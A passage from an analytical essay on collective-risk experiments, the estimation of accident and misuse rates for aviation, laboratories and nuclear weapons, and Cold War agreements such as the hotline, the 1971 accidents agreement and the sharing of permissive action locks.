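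Each of the four treatments had ten groups. In the first, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. In the second, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, both were unknown. After the students had chosen, a computerised wheel set the unknown numbers, with every value equally likely.

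| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided disaster | Average group pledge (chips) | Average group contribution (chips) | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 | 98% |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 | 98% |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 | 18% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 | 25% |

Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster in 18 of 20 cases, and uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In each of the two failures, one student gave far less than promised. Among the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, disaster was certain in 16 and at least 80% likely in the other four. The wheel used to choose the threshold then landed on an amount higher than the group had contributed in all four cases.

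The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 and every student buys 15 chips, each ends up with €12.50, not counting a €20 fee for taking part. If one student buys nothing instead, that student saves €6, but the group misses the threshold and the student ends up with €2.75. Even if the loss were only €10, the student would get €7.75, which is still less than €12.50. But if nobody buys any chips, each student ends up €4 down, and no single student can reach the threshold alone. This is a coordination game, like the two-state example at a 25% risk of disaster.

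If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group does best by buying all 200 chips, which leaves each student with €10. A student who doesn't buy the ten expensive chips saves €10 and raises the chance of disaster only from zero to 10%. That costs the student €1.50 in expected losses and €0.50 in lost benefits from the chips, so the student expects to end up with €18. Every other student has the same incentive, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again. If they all keep cutting back until nobody buys any chips, each ends up with a loss of €4.

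When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, each step of restraint reduces the danger only slightly, so each player would rather leave the next step to somebody else. The risk of an accident in a large nuclear arsenal is probably similar, since dismantling one warhead lowers it only a little.

The students' promises did not reliably predict what they would do. Groups that did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but gave about half as much. Questionnaire answers suggest this was because students who knew the threshold mostly used their announcements to agree on a plan, while those who did not know it tried to sound realistic or to get others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that treaties need some other way to make cooperation worthwhile. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer and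 restricts trade with countries that stay outside it.

### How much uncertainty is too much

The same payoffs determine when cooperation should break down. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents to the buyer, so it is worth buying only if it reduces the buyer's expected loss by at least 95 cents. If the possible thresholds span *w* chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*, which reduces the expected loss by 15/*w* euros. This is at least 95 cents only if *w* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8.

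*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction by comparing five ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
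| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145-to-155 treatment each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the 140-to-160 treatment, every group suffered the disaster. Widening the range from 3% to 7% on either side of 150 was therefore enough to destroy cooperation.

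These percentages apply only to this game, not to real technologies. By the same formula, a loss of €150 instead of €15 would move the dividing line from 15.8 chips to 158, and cooperation could survive even if the threshold might be anywhere from 100 to 200. In theory, governments can tolerate much more uncertainty about the threshold if the disaster is very large compared with what they give up through restraint. Because the average loss was €15 in every treatment, the experiments do not test this prediction, and they show only that people can cope with a loss that varies moderately around a known average.

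Better information might help groups that don't know how much they must contribute to prevent a shared loss. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people at an Australian university play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each person had $40, and a group whose total contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 had no effect. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 sharply increased contributions and more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss compared with groups that got no warning, although the difference in that chance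 was not statistically reliable with only ten groups per treatment.

A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 online players in groups of five, with 25 groups in each treatment. Each player had 40 tokens. All 25 groups succeeded when they knew they needed 100 tokens, half of their combined holdings, but only 16 did when they knew they needed 150, or three quarters. Knowing the threshold is therefore not always enough when restraint requires a larger sacrifice.

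Other groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that it was really between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155. Both sets of groups increased their contributions, but only seven groups in the first set and nine in the second reached 150 tokens. Seven groups also reached 150 when they knew from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200, so the warnings brought no clear improvement.

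Uncertainty did less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Nearly all the groups facing an unknown threshold between 100 and 200 tokens contributed at least 100. Players could watch each other's contributions over ten rounds. The payoffs were also more favourable, so by the researchers' calculation even purely selfish players should have contributed about 107 tokens between them. Whether an unknown threshold makes cooperation collapse depends on how much protection players get from their own contributions.

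### A race between two rivals

In all of these games, the players share a danger but do not compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online players competed as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of that player's choices that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

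From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers planned the comparison between 60% and 90% in advance and found no difference. They added the 10% version later. Players chose unsafe development significantly more often in that version when the researchers compared each player's average, but the difference was not significant in a fuller analysis that also accounted for personal characteristics and the course of the race.

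The rules help explain why a much higher risk changed so little. In a race of the expected nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright and expects about 99 units, even at the 90% maximum, because one unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback. If both are always unsafe at that maximum, each expects only about 7. At the 10% maximum, two players who are always unsafe expect about 61 each, so they have no joint reason for restraint.

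A player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the opponent had just done so. In one analysis the odds were about 2.4 times as high, but the link was only borderline significant in another that allowed for lasting differences between pairs. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. Falling behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two most detailed analyses, and only when both players had just chosen safe development. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing, and they caution that neither shows cause and effect.

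In this race, a setback ruins the winner but does not harm the rival. The experiment therefore shows that a large prize can outweigh a high failure rate when the harm falls only on the side using the technology. It does not show how rivals would behave if one side's recklessness could ruin both.

### From students to governments

Governments can communicate far more than the players could, which should help them. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when members could share how they felt about the game and its prospects, although committed free riders did not change their behaviour. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three rich players began by paying nothing while three poor ones paid the maximum. Non-binding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of avoiding the loss, because the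 rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. But the students in Magdeburg could also make pledges, and most broke them when cheating earned them more. Communication helps rivals coordinate when they would want to keep their promises anyway, but it is much less reliable in a prisoner's dilemma.

Many of the most important arms agreements have had only two parties. In Barrett and Dannenberg's two treatments with a known threshold, two of the 200 students made their groups fail by giving far less than they had pledged. If each member has a 1% chance of doing this, a group of ten fails about 10% of the time and a pair about 2%. Having fewer parties reduces this risk but does not remove the prisoner's dilemma, because the dividing line of 15.8 chips does not depend on the number of players.

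The small stakes are less of a problem than they seem, because the calculations depend on the ratios between payoffs and would not change if every payoff were multiplied by a million. The ratios may be wrong, however, and Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot match theirs to the real costs and uncertainties of climate policy. The players also risked only money that the experimenters had given them, and in most of the games they learned the result within the hour. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later experiment by Milinski that varied when the reward for success came. Seven of ten groups reached the target when the reward came soonest, four of ten when it came later, and none of eleven when it was the planting of oak trees for future generations. A government that gives up a weapon now to prevent an accident decades away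 is closer to the last case.

Most of the early experiments used students, but later ones drew on wider groups, such as Hurlstone and colleagues' online players, who were aged 18 to 79. A bigger difference between players and governments is that the players decided for themselves, while a government answers to voters, generals and allies. Language models are not yet a good substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the AI race and found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the game.

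Players in these experiments could not cheat in secret, because they saw what each person had contributed, either after every round or at the end. They were uncertain only about the threshold, the size of the loss or whether the loss would happen. The experiments therefore cannot test the argument that frequent accidents hinder agreement by making violations hard to identify. The players also knew the exact odds, while the failure rates of real technologies are much less certain.

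The shared-loss games also had no equivalent of military advantage. A player who contributed nothing might save money at the others' expense but could not use it to dominate them. The AI race experiment did have a winner and a loser, and the level of risk made little difference in it. That result fits the view that a technology's value to its owner matters more than its failure rate. But the experiment also replaced the shared loss with a private one, so either change could explain the result.

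## How failure and misuse rates are estimated

Unlike the players in the laboratory games, governments have to estimate the odds of a disaster. Airlines fly tens of millions of times a year and their crashes are hard to hide, but laboratories report only some of their accidents. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, so analysts have to estimate that rate from events that might have led to an explosion.

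### Airline accidents

ICAO counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled commercial flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. With so many flights, the estimate is fairly precise. If accidents vary randomly around a steady average, a count of 85 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.8 to 2.8 per million. The measured rate still varies between years, and was 1.87 in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). Armies can similarly measure the dud rates of munitions by firing large numbers of them.

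The count also depends on the definition of an accident. For 2025, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, while Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 101. IATA includes damage only if repairs would cost more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so less serious accidents gradually qualify, which would make the industry appear less safe over time even if its safety had not changed.

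Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025 by ICAO's count, but rose from seven to eight by IATA's. Either change could easily be due to chance. If two equally safe years had 14 fatal accidents between them, the split would be at least as uneven as ten and four 18% of the time. Longer periods are more informative. IATA recorded one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

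A global average can also hide large differences between regions. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.16, by IATA's count. A government that worries about a particular country's aircraft needs that country's rate, which is estimated from far fewer flights.

### Laboratory infections and escapes

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and media reports and found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. They warn that the true numbers may be much higher. American laboratories accounted for 238 of the infections and Chinese ones for 11, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than in safety. The number of escapes is also a poor measure of harm, since a single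 leak from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, infected 10,528 people.

In the latest survey, *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues analysed 1,126 incidents and found that 7.2% were fatal and 13.1% led to outbreaks of at least five cases. These are shares of reported incidents, and serious incidents are more likely to be reported. If every fatal incident was reported but only a tenth of the others were, the true share of fatal incidents would be 0.8%.

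There is some direct evidence of how incomplete the records of laboratory accidents are. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites an American series in which only 64% of the infections had been published, and the series itself could include only infections its compiler knew about. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes every earlier list as incomplete, partly because the original case studies depend on self-reporting. Many countries do not require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023).

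Official records can list far more incidents than published ones. Blacksell and colleagues found seven escapes from American laboratories in nearly 22 years. US regulators received 193 reports of releases in 2018 alone, according to an official report that the campaign group Judicial Watch obtained. Much of the gap probably arises because the regulators count a worker's exposure to a dangerous agent as a release even if nothing leaves the building.

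To turn a count into a rate, researchers also need to know how many laboratories or experiments could have had an accident. The international surveys lack this information, as do most collections of AI incidents. Canada is an exception, because it licenses laboratories and requires them to report exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) recorded 40 incidents, or 38 per 1,000 licences. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) recorded 71, or 67.5 per 1,000. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but the totals do not show whether laboratories had more accidents or reported more of them. Few exposures make anyone ill. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022)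 describes only nine incidents that led to infections.

### How many nuclear accidents the US military would accept

In the 1950s, American military analysts tried to decide how often they could tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion. Their best-known answer is the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), often called the Sandia report after the New Mexico base where they worked. It took its standard from a 1955 Army study, which estimated what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar harm to each major American catastrophe of the previous 50 years. Because the country had survived these catastrophes, the Army inferred that it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. The Army set the peacetime limits at roughly a tenth of that rate.

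| Power of the explosion | Accidents allowed in peacetime |
|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 years |

These limits apply to the whole stockpile. Together they would allow an accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years, most likely with a yield of less than a kiloton.

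To get a limit for a single weapon, the analysts multiplied the yearly limit by the weapon's years in service and divided by the number of weapons. For example, if 5,000 weapons share a limit of 1 in 20,000 a year and each serves for ten years, each can have a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding by accident during its life. The analysts adopted this figure as their general design goal. They guessed that human error would cause about ten times as many accidents as faulty components, so they set a limit of 1 in 100 million for components alone. If the goal would make a weapon militarily unusable, they would accept a chance 200 times higher, 1 in 50,000, for weapons of over 10 kilotons that were kept ready for use.

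In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Martin Hellman of Stanford University criticises the arithmetic. He assumes that the limits allowed as many deaths a year as natural disasters cause, or about 500. An explosion that happens once in 100,000 years would then have to kill 50 million Americans, which he finds ridiculous. But the peacetime limits were about a tenth of the disaster rate, which lowers the figure to a more plausible 5 million.

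All these numbers describe what the military would accept, not how often its weapons would fail. The same is true of the standard the United States adopted in 1968, which Elise Rowan describes in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* by Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015). Under that standard, a warhead may have at most a 1 in a billion chance of exploding prematurely during its life in normal conditions, and at most a 1 in a million chance in an accident such as an aircraft fire. The second limit assumes the accident has already happened, so it does not cover how often aircraft carrying warheads catch fire.

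### Estimating the risk of nuclear war

Engineers estimate the risk of events that have never happened by breaking them into steps, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates it with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures punctured a tank. An analyst could have estimated the probabilities of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft, then multiplied the probabilities of all four. After that one crash, Concorde went from being statistically the safest airliner to the most dangerous, because it had flown so few flights.

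Hellman treats nuclear deterrence in a similar way. When Hellman wrote, the world had lived with deterrence for 66 years without a nuclear war, but war had come close in some of those years, above all during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hellman estimates the yearly risk of a major nuclear war by ruling out values that seem too high or too low. At 10% a year, the chance of 66 years without a war would have been only about 1 in 1,000. At 0.1% a year, the world could expect about one war in 1,000 years. Hellman thinks this is too low, because that period would include about 15 crises like the Cuban one, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. Hellman therefore arrives at about 1% a year.

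The lower limit depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. If one such crisis occurs every 66 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% means that each has about a 7% chance of ending in war. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, which implies a yearly risk of 0.5% to 0.8%. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, which implies only 0.015%. The frequency of such crises is also very uncertain, because one crisis in 66 years is statistically compatible with a true rate of anything from one every 12 years to one every 2,600.

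Rowan points out that analysts making such assessments may overlook a scenario or treat failures as independent when a single event can cause several. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up and crash defeated three of the four safety switches on one of them. If each switch had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be one in a trillion, but after an accident that defeats three at once, it would be 1 in 1,000.

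Human behaviour is even harder to quantify. Rowan cites an analyst who put the chance of a navy operator making a certain mistake at one in a million, based only on the operator being well trained. Hellman's inputs can be just as rough. Hellman suggests a probability of 50% for one step in a 1999 confrontation between NATO and Russian troops because one of the two generals involved was willing to take the risk. An estimate that leaves people out can also be too high, since officers have repeatedly prevented disaster by refusing to believe a false alarm.

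In *A Limit to Safety*, John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, doubts that anyone can list the possible accidents in advance. He draws on the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed by studying hazardous technologies such as nuclear power plants. In some complex systems, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly linked, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it. Backup devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. If Borrie is right, failure rates estimated from known chains of events will tend to be too low. A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that good organisation can make even very hazardous systems extremely safe.

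Near misses do not settle this dispute. Borrie reproduces a list of 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when states came close to using nuclear weapons. None ended in a nuclear explosion, which optimists can credit to safeguards and pessimists to luck. Even if all near misses were independent and equally dangerous, this record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 21% that the next one ends in an explosion.

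### What a clean record can show

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* every year and has not happened in 80 years. The chance of going 80 years without it is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. This is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate, because any higher rate would make 80 years without the disaster less than 5% likely. The bound rules out high rates but does little to distinguish between lower ones.

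| True yearly rate | Chance of 80 clean years | Chance of a disaster in the next 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 in 500 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 98% | 2% |

A clean record is about five times as likely if the rate is 1 in 5,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 50. This is evidence of safety, but it is too weak to settle a disagreement. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by five to one, while someone who initially favoured the higher rate by ten to one should still favour it by two to one. Lowering the upper bound to below 1 in 50 would take about 150 clean years, and lowering it to below 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000.

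The calculation also assumes the risk is constant. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. A long quiet period therefore provides little information about how the next crisis will end.

Expert forecasts have not resolved the uncertainty. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who told Congress that the risk of a nuclear attack was 10% to 20% a year, and Henry Kissinger, who said in a 2010 documentary that the use of nuclear weapons within some ten-year period was "very possible" if nothing changed. Hellman converts Kissinger's statement to 10% a year, or 65% over ten years, which may be more than Kissinger intended. The chance of getting from 2010 to 2026 without an attack would have been only 3% at a risk of 20% a year, but 19% at 10% a year, so the lower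 forecast remains possible.

### Deliberate misuse

Misuse is harder to count than accidents because the people responsible try to hide it. American laboratories reported no thefts of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in 2018, according to the report that Judicial Watch obtained. They failed to account for such material eight times, and the FBI found no link to crime in any of these cases. But a thief could take a tiny sample of a bacterium and grow more, leaving the inventory intact.

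Biological attacks by non-state groups are so rare that the total depends on what counts as an attack. In 1984, a religious group in Oregon gave 751 people salmonella poisoning. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, with no known casualties. Aum's attempts would add several cases to a count of attempted attacks but none to a count of deaths. Nuclear smuggling statistics have a different flaw, since they include only cases that the authorities discover and report. Better border checks can therefore raise the number of recorded cases while reducing smuggling.

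Hijackings are much easier to count because they happen in public, but past rates can still be a poor guide to future ones. Hijackings were common around 1970 and became much rarer after airports began to screen passengers. But attackers, unlike faulty tyres, respond to new safety measures by looking for another way in. A newer threat to aircraft is deliberate interference with satellite navigation. Between 2023 and 2025, reports to IATA of jamming rose by 67%, and reports of spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft about its position, rose by 193%. Rowan notes that the US National Academies advised against relying on probabilistic risk assessment to improve security at nuclear weapons sites, because the likelihood of an attack is difficult to quantify.

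### Who produces the numbers

Rival governments come closest to sharing a set of figures in aviation. ICAO has 193 member states, and the Chicago Convention requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of their reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as required. Regional rates ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa.

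In biology, national regulators largely judge their own systems. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025) describes the number of incidents at American laboratories in 2024 as small and says none posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so other governments cannot check these claims.

The departments and laboratories that build, maintain and deploy American nuclear weapons also assess their safety, as Rowan points out, and they keep most of the details secret. Borrie finds that Britain and other nuclear states have disclosed even less. Each government therefore knows much more about its own failure rate than about its rival's. It also has reason to distrust its rival's figures, because a state benefits from a low estimate if it wants to keep a weapon and from a high one if it wants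 to restrict it. Disagreement about the danger can leave both sides worse off, as in the two-state example. Disclosure can also come too late to help negotiators. The US military classified the 1957 report as secret, and the journalist Eric Schlosser had to use the Freedom of Information Act to get a copy for a book published in 2013.

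## Nuclear technology: accidents, spread and the agreements that followed

Governments have never had a reliable figure for the risk of accidental nuclear war, but since 1963 they have made several agreements to reduce it. They have also agreed to restrict the spread of nuclear weapons, report reactor accidents and limit their arsenals. Fear of failure or misuse influenced all of these agreements to varying degrees.

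### The Cuban crisis and the hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had no direct communications link. The Americans took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Neither government fully controlled its own forces. On 27 October an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another without Moscow's permission. Either event could have started a war that neither leader wanted.

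The hotline agreement of June 1963 set up a teleprinter link by cable, with a radio circuit in reserve. The link lets one side explain an accident before the other reacts, though it does not make accidents rarer. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American warplanes were flying towards the ship. Fear of failure and of unauthorised action clearly motivated the agreement, which required neither side to give up any weapons.

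The Cuban missile crisis also made Soviet leaders worry about their own side. Fidel Castro had urged them to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. *Warsaw Pact*, a history of the alliance's nuclear planning, reports that the crisis strengthened Moscow's determination to keep strict central command of all nuclear operations, including those with its allies. A government can tighten control of its own weapons without a treaty, because it does not need its rival's consent.

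### Palomares and Thule

From 1961 to 1968 the US Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* explains that these bombers could strike back even if a Soviet attack destroyed their airfields. The flights added to an already poor safety record. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Lost Sky Found Sea* counts 20 accidents between 1950 and 1966 involving Air Force aircraft carrying nuclear weapons.

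In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares. One of its four hydrogen bombs fell into the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover it. The conventional explosives in two others went off and spread plutonium over the countryside. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule air base in Greenland, and its four bombs broke up and scattered radioactive debris.

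American officials had foreseen such accidents. Early bombs kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule until the crew armed them, but newer designs sealed it inside, which made the weapons quicker to use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes a 1958 warning from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that a crash could scatter plutonium and force an evacuation. Sandia, a weapons laboratory, warned in a 1959 study that an accidental nuclear explosion might also provoke public and diplomatic reactions that forced cuts in military readiness, or be mistaken for the start of a war.

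Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both had diplomatic consequences. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), which introduces a declassified State Department history of the crashes, reports that Spain refused to let nuclear-armed aircraft fly over its territory again. Denmark also made the United States agree to consult it before flying nuclear weapons over Greenland or storing them there. These restrictions came from the countries where the bombs had fallen rather than from the Soviet Union.

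The United States ended the armed flights after the Thule crash. Senior Defense Department officials had been trying to stop them for several years, according to Unredacted, and the accident gave them the opportunity. By then the country had built up its long-range missiles, so it depended less on bombers to survive a first strike. The flights' declining military value had already made the decision easier, and the accident probably settled it.

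The flights also endangered both rivals. A B-52 flew over the early-warning radar station at Thule around the clock so that its crew could report an attack if the station lost contact. If the bomber had crashed onto the station, it could have cut off both the radar and the crew's reports, much as an attack would have.

### The accidents agreement of 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. Their delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. Each group produced an agreement, and the two governments signed both on 30 September 1971. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the full text of the agreement on nuclear accidents.

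| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each side maintains and improves its own precautions against accidental or unauthorised use, as it thinks necessary |
| 2 | Each immediately reports any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war; the weapon's owner tries to make it harmless or destroy it |
| 3 | Each immediately reports unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war |
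| 4 | Each gives advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its territory towards the other |
| 5 | In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each acts so as to reduce the chance of misinterpretation, and may give or request information |
| 6 | Both use the hotline for urgent messages |
| 7 | Both consult on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments |
| 8 | The agreement has no end date |
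| 9 | It takes effect on signature |

The agreement covers both failure and unauthorised use, but it requires little. Each side decides what precautions it needs and whether an incident is serious enough to report, and there are no inspections. The agreement also allows each side to keep nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

The negotiating record shows that both sides worried about false alarms. In April 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that a country with early-warning systems could launch its missiles before an enemy strike reached them. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether he meant that a government should launch on signals that might be wrong. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973) reports that Semenov denied any connection with accidental launches. After Smith assured him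 that the United States rejected such a policy, the Soviet side considered the matter closed. The American delegation had noted, however, that Soviet uncertainty about US policy might help deter an attack.

The Soviet Union's main interest was in preventing misuse by a third country, especially a "provocative attack", in which another state tries to draw the superpowers into war with each other. In July 1970 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political point for his country. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger compares one Soviet proposal to an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. China was the most likely target, and the index to the State Department's SALT documents links it with provocative attacks. Dobrynin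 offered to drop the clause if it was an obstacle, and the final agreement has no such provision.

Little evidence suggests that the Palomares and Thule crashes drove the negotiations. Neither crash appears in the State Department's account of how the agreement began, in the July 1970 conversation or in the history of the launch-on-warning exchange. These sources are only part of the record, and the negotiators certainly knew about the crashes. But Article 2 might not have required either crash to be reported, because it covers only incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war.

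The agreement was easy to complete because it demanded little. In August 1971 the White House authorised its delegation to conclude the agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT, according to the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971). Like the hotline agreement, it did not need the Senate's consent.

### Sharing locks with rivals

The United States has occasionally helped rivals keep control of their weapons, as CNAS recommends. The best-known device for keeping such control is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a weapon. It protects mainly against misuse, such as a launch by a rogue officer or a terrorist's use of a stolen bomb.

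In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares two cases in which the United States helped another nuclear power with safety and security technology and two in which it withheld help. He explains the difference by arguing that more complex technology takes more trust to share. A general description is enough for a simple device, but complex ones require practical know-how that is hard to write down, so experts have to work closely together without revealing weapons secrets. They can do this only if they already know and trust each other.

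| Recipient | What sharing required | Ties between weapons experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The general idea of a simple lock | Weak | Shared |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Joint work on complex systems | Strong | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Joint work on complex systems | Too weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan, after its 1998 tests | Joint work on complex systems | Too weak | Withheld |

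In the first case, the Kennedy administration ordered locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962 and then made the idea public so that the Soviet Union could copy it. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a speech that December. The Soviet Union had a use for them because, under a procedure described in *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025), specialists fitted warheads to missiles in their silos and then handed the armed weapons to the launch crews.

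The help to Russia went much further. American and Soviet weapons scientists had worked together in 1988 to measure each other's nuclear tests, and their laboratories built closer ties after the Soviet Union collapsed. Under a December 1994 agreement, they exchanged unclassified work on protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

The United States and China both wanted to work together, but they had less time to build trust. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was eager to learn and the United States was eager to resume a collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. Cooperation began with general science in the 1970s, but the weapons laboratories made contact only in the 1990s. These contacts collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of Chinese espionage. Official cooperation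 on nuclear security has since stopped again. The NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, helped host unofficial talks near Beijing in July 2026.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also attributes the failures with China and Pakistan to a lack of earlier contact. Unlike Ding, RAND thinks earlier contact also mattered in the Soviet case. Some American and Soviet scientists had met at conferences since the 1950s, but McNaughton's speech did not depend on these meetings, so Ding's account of that case seems more convincing.

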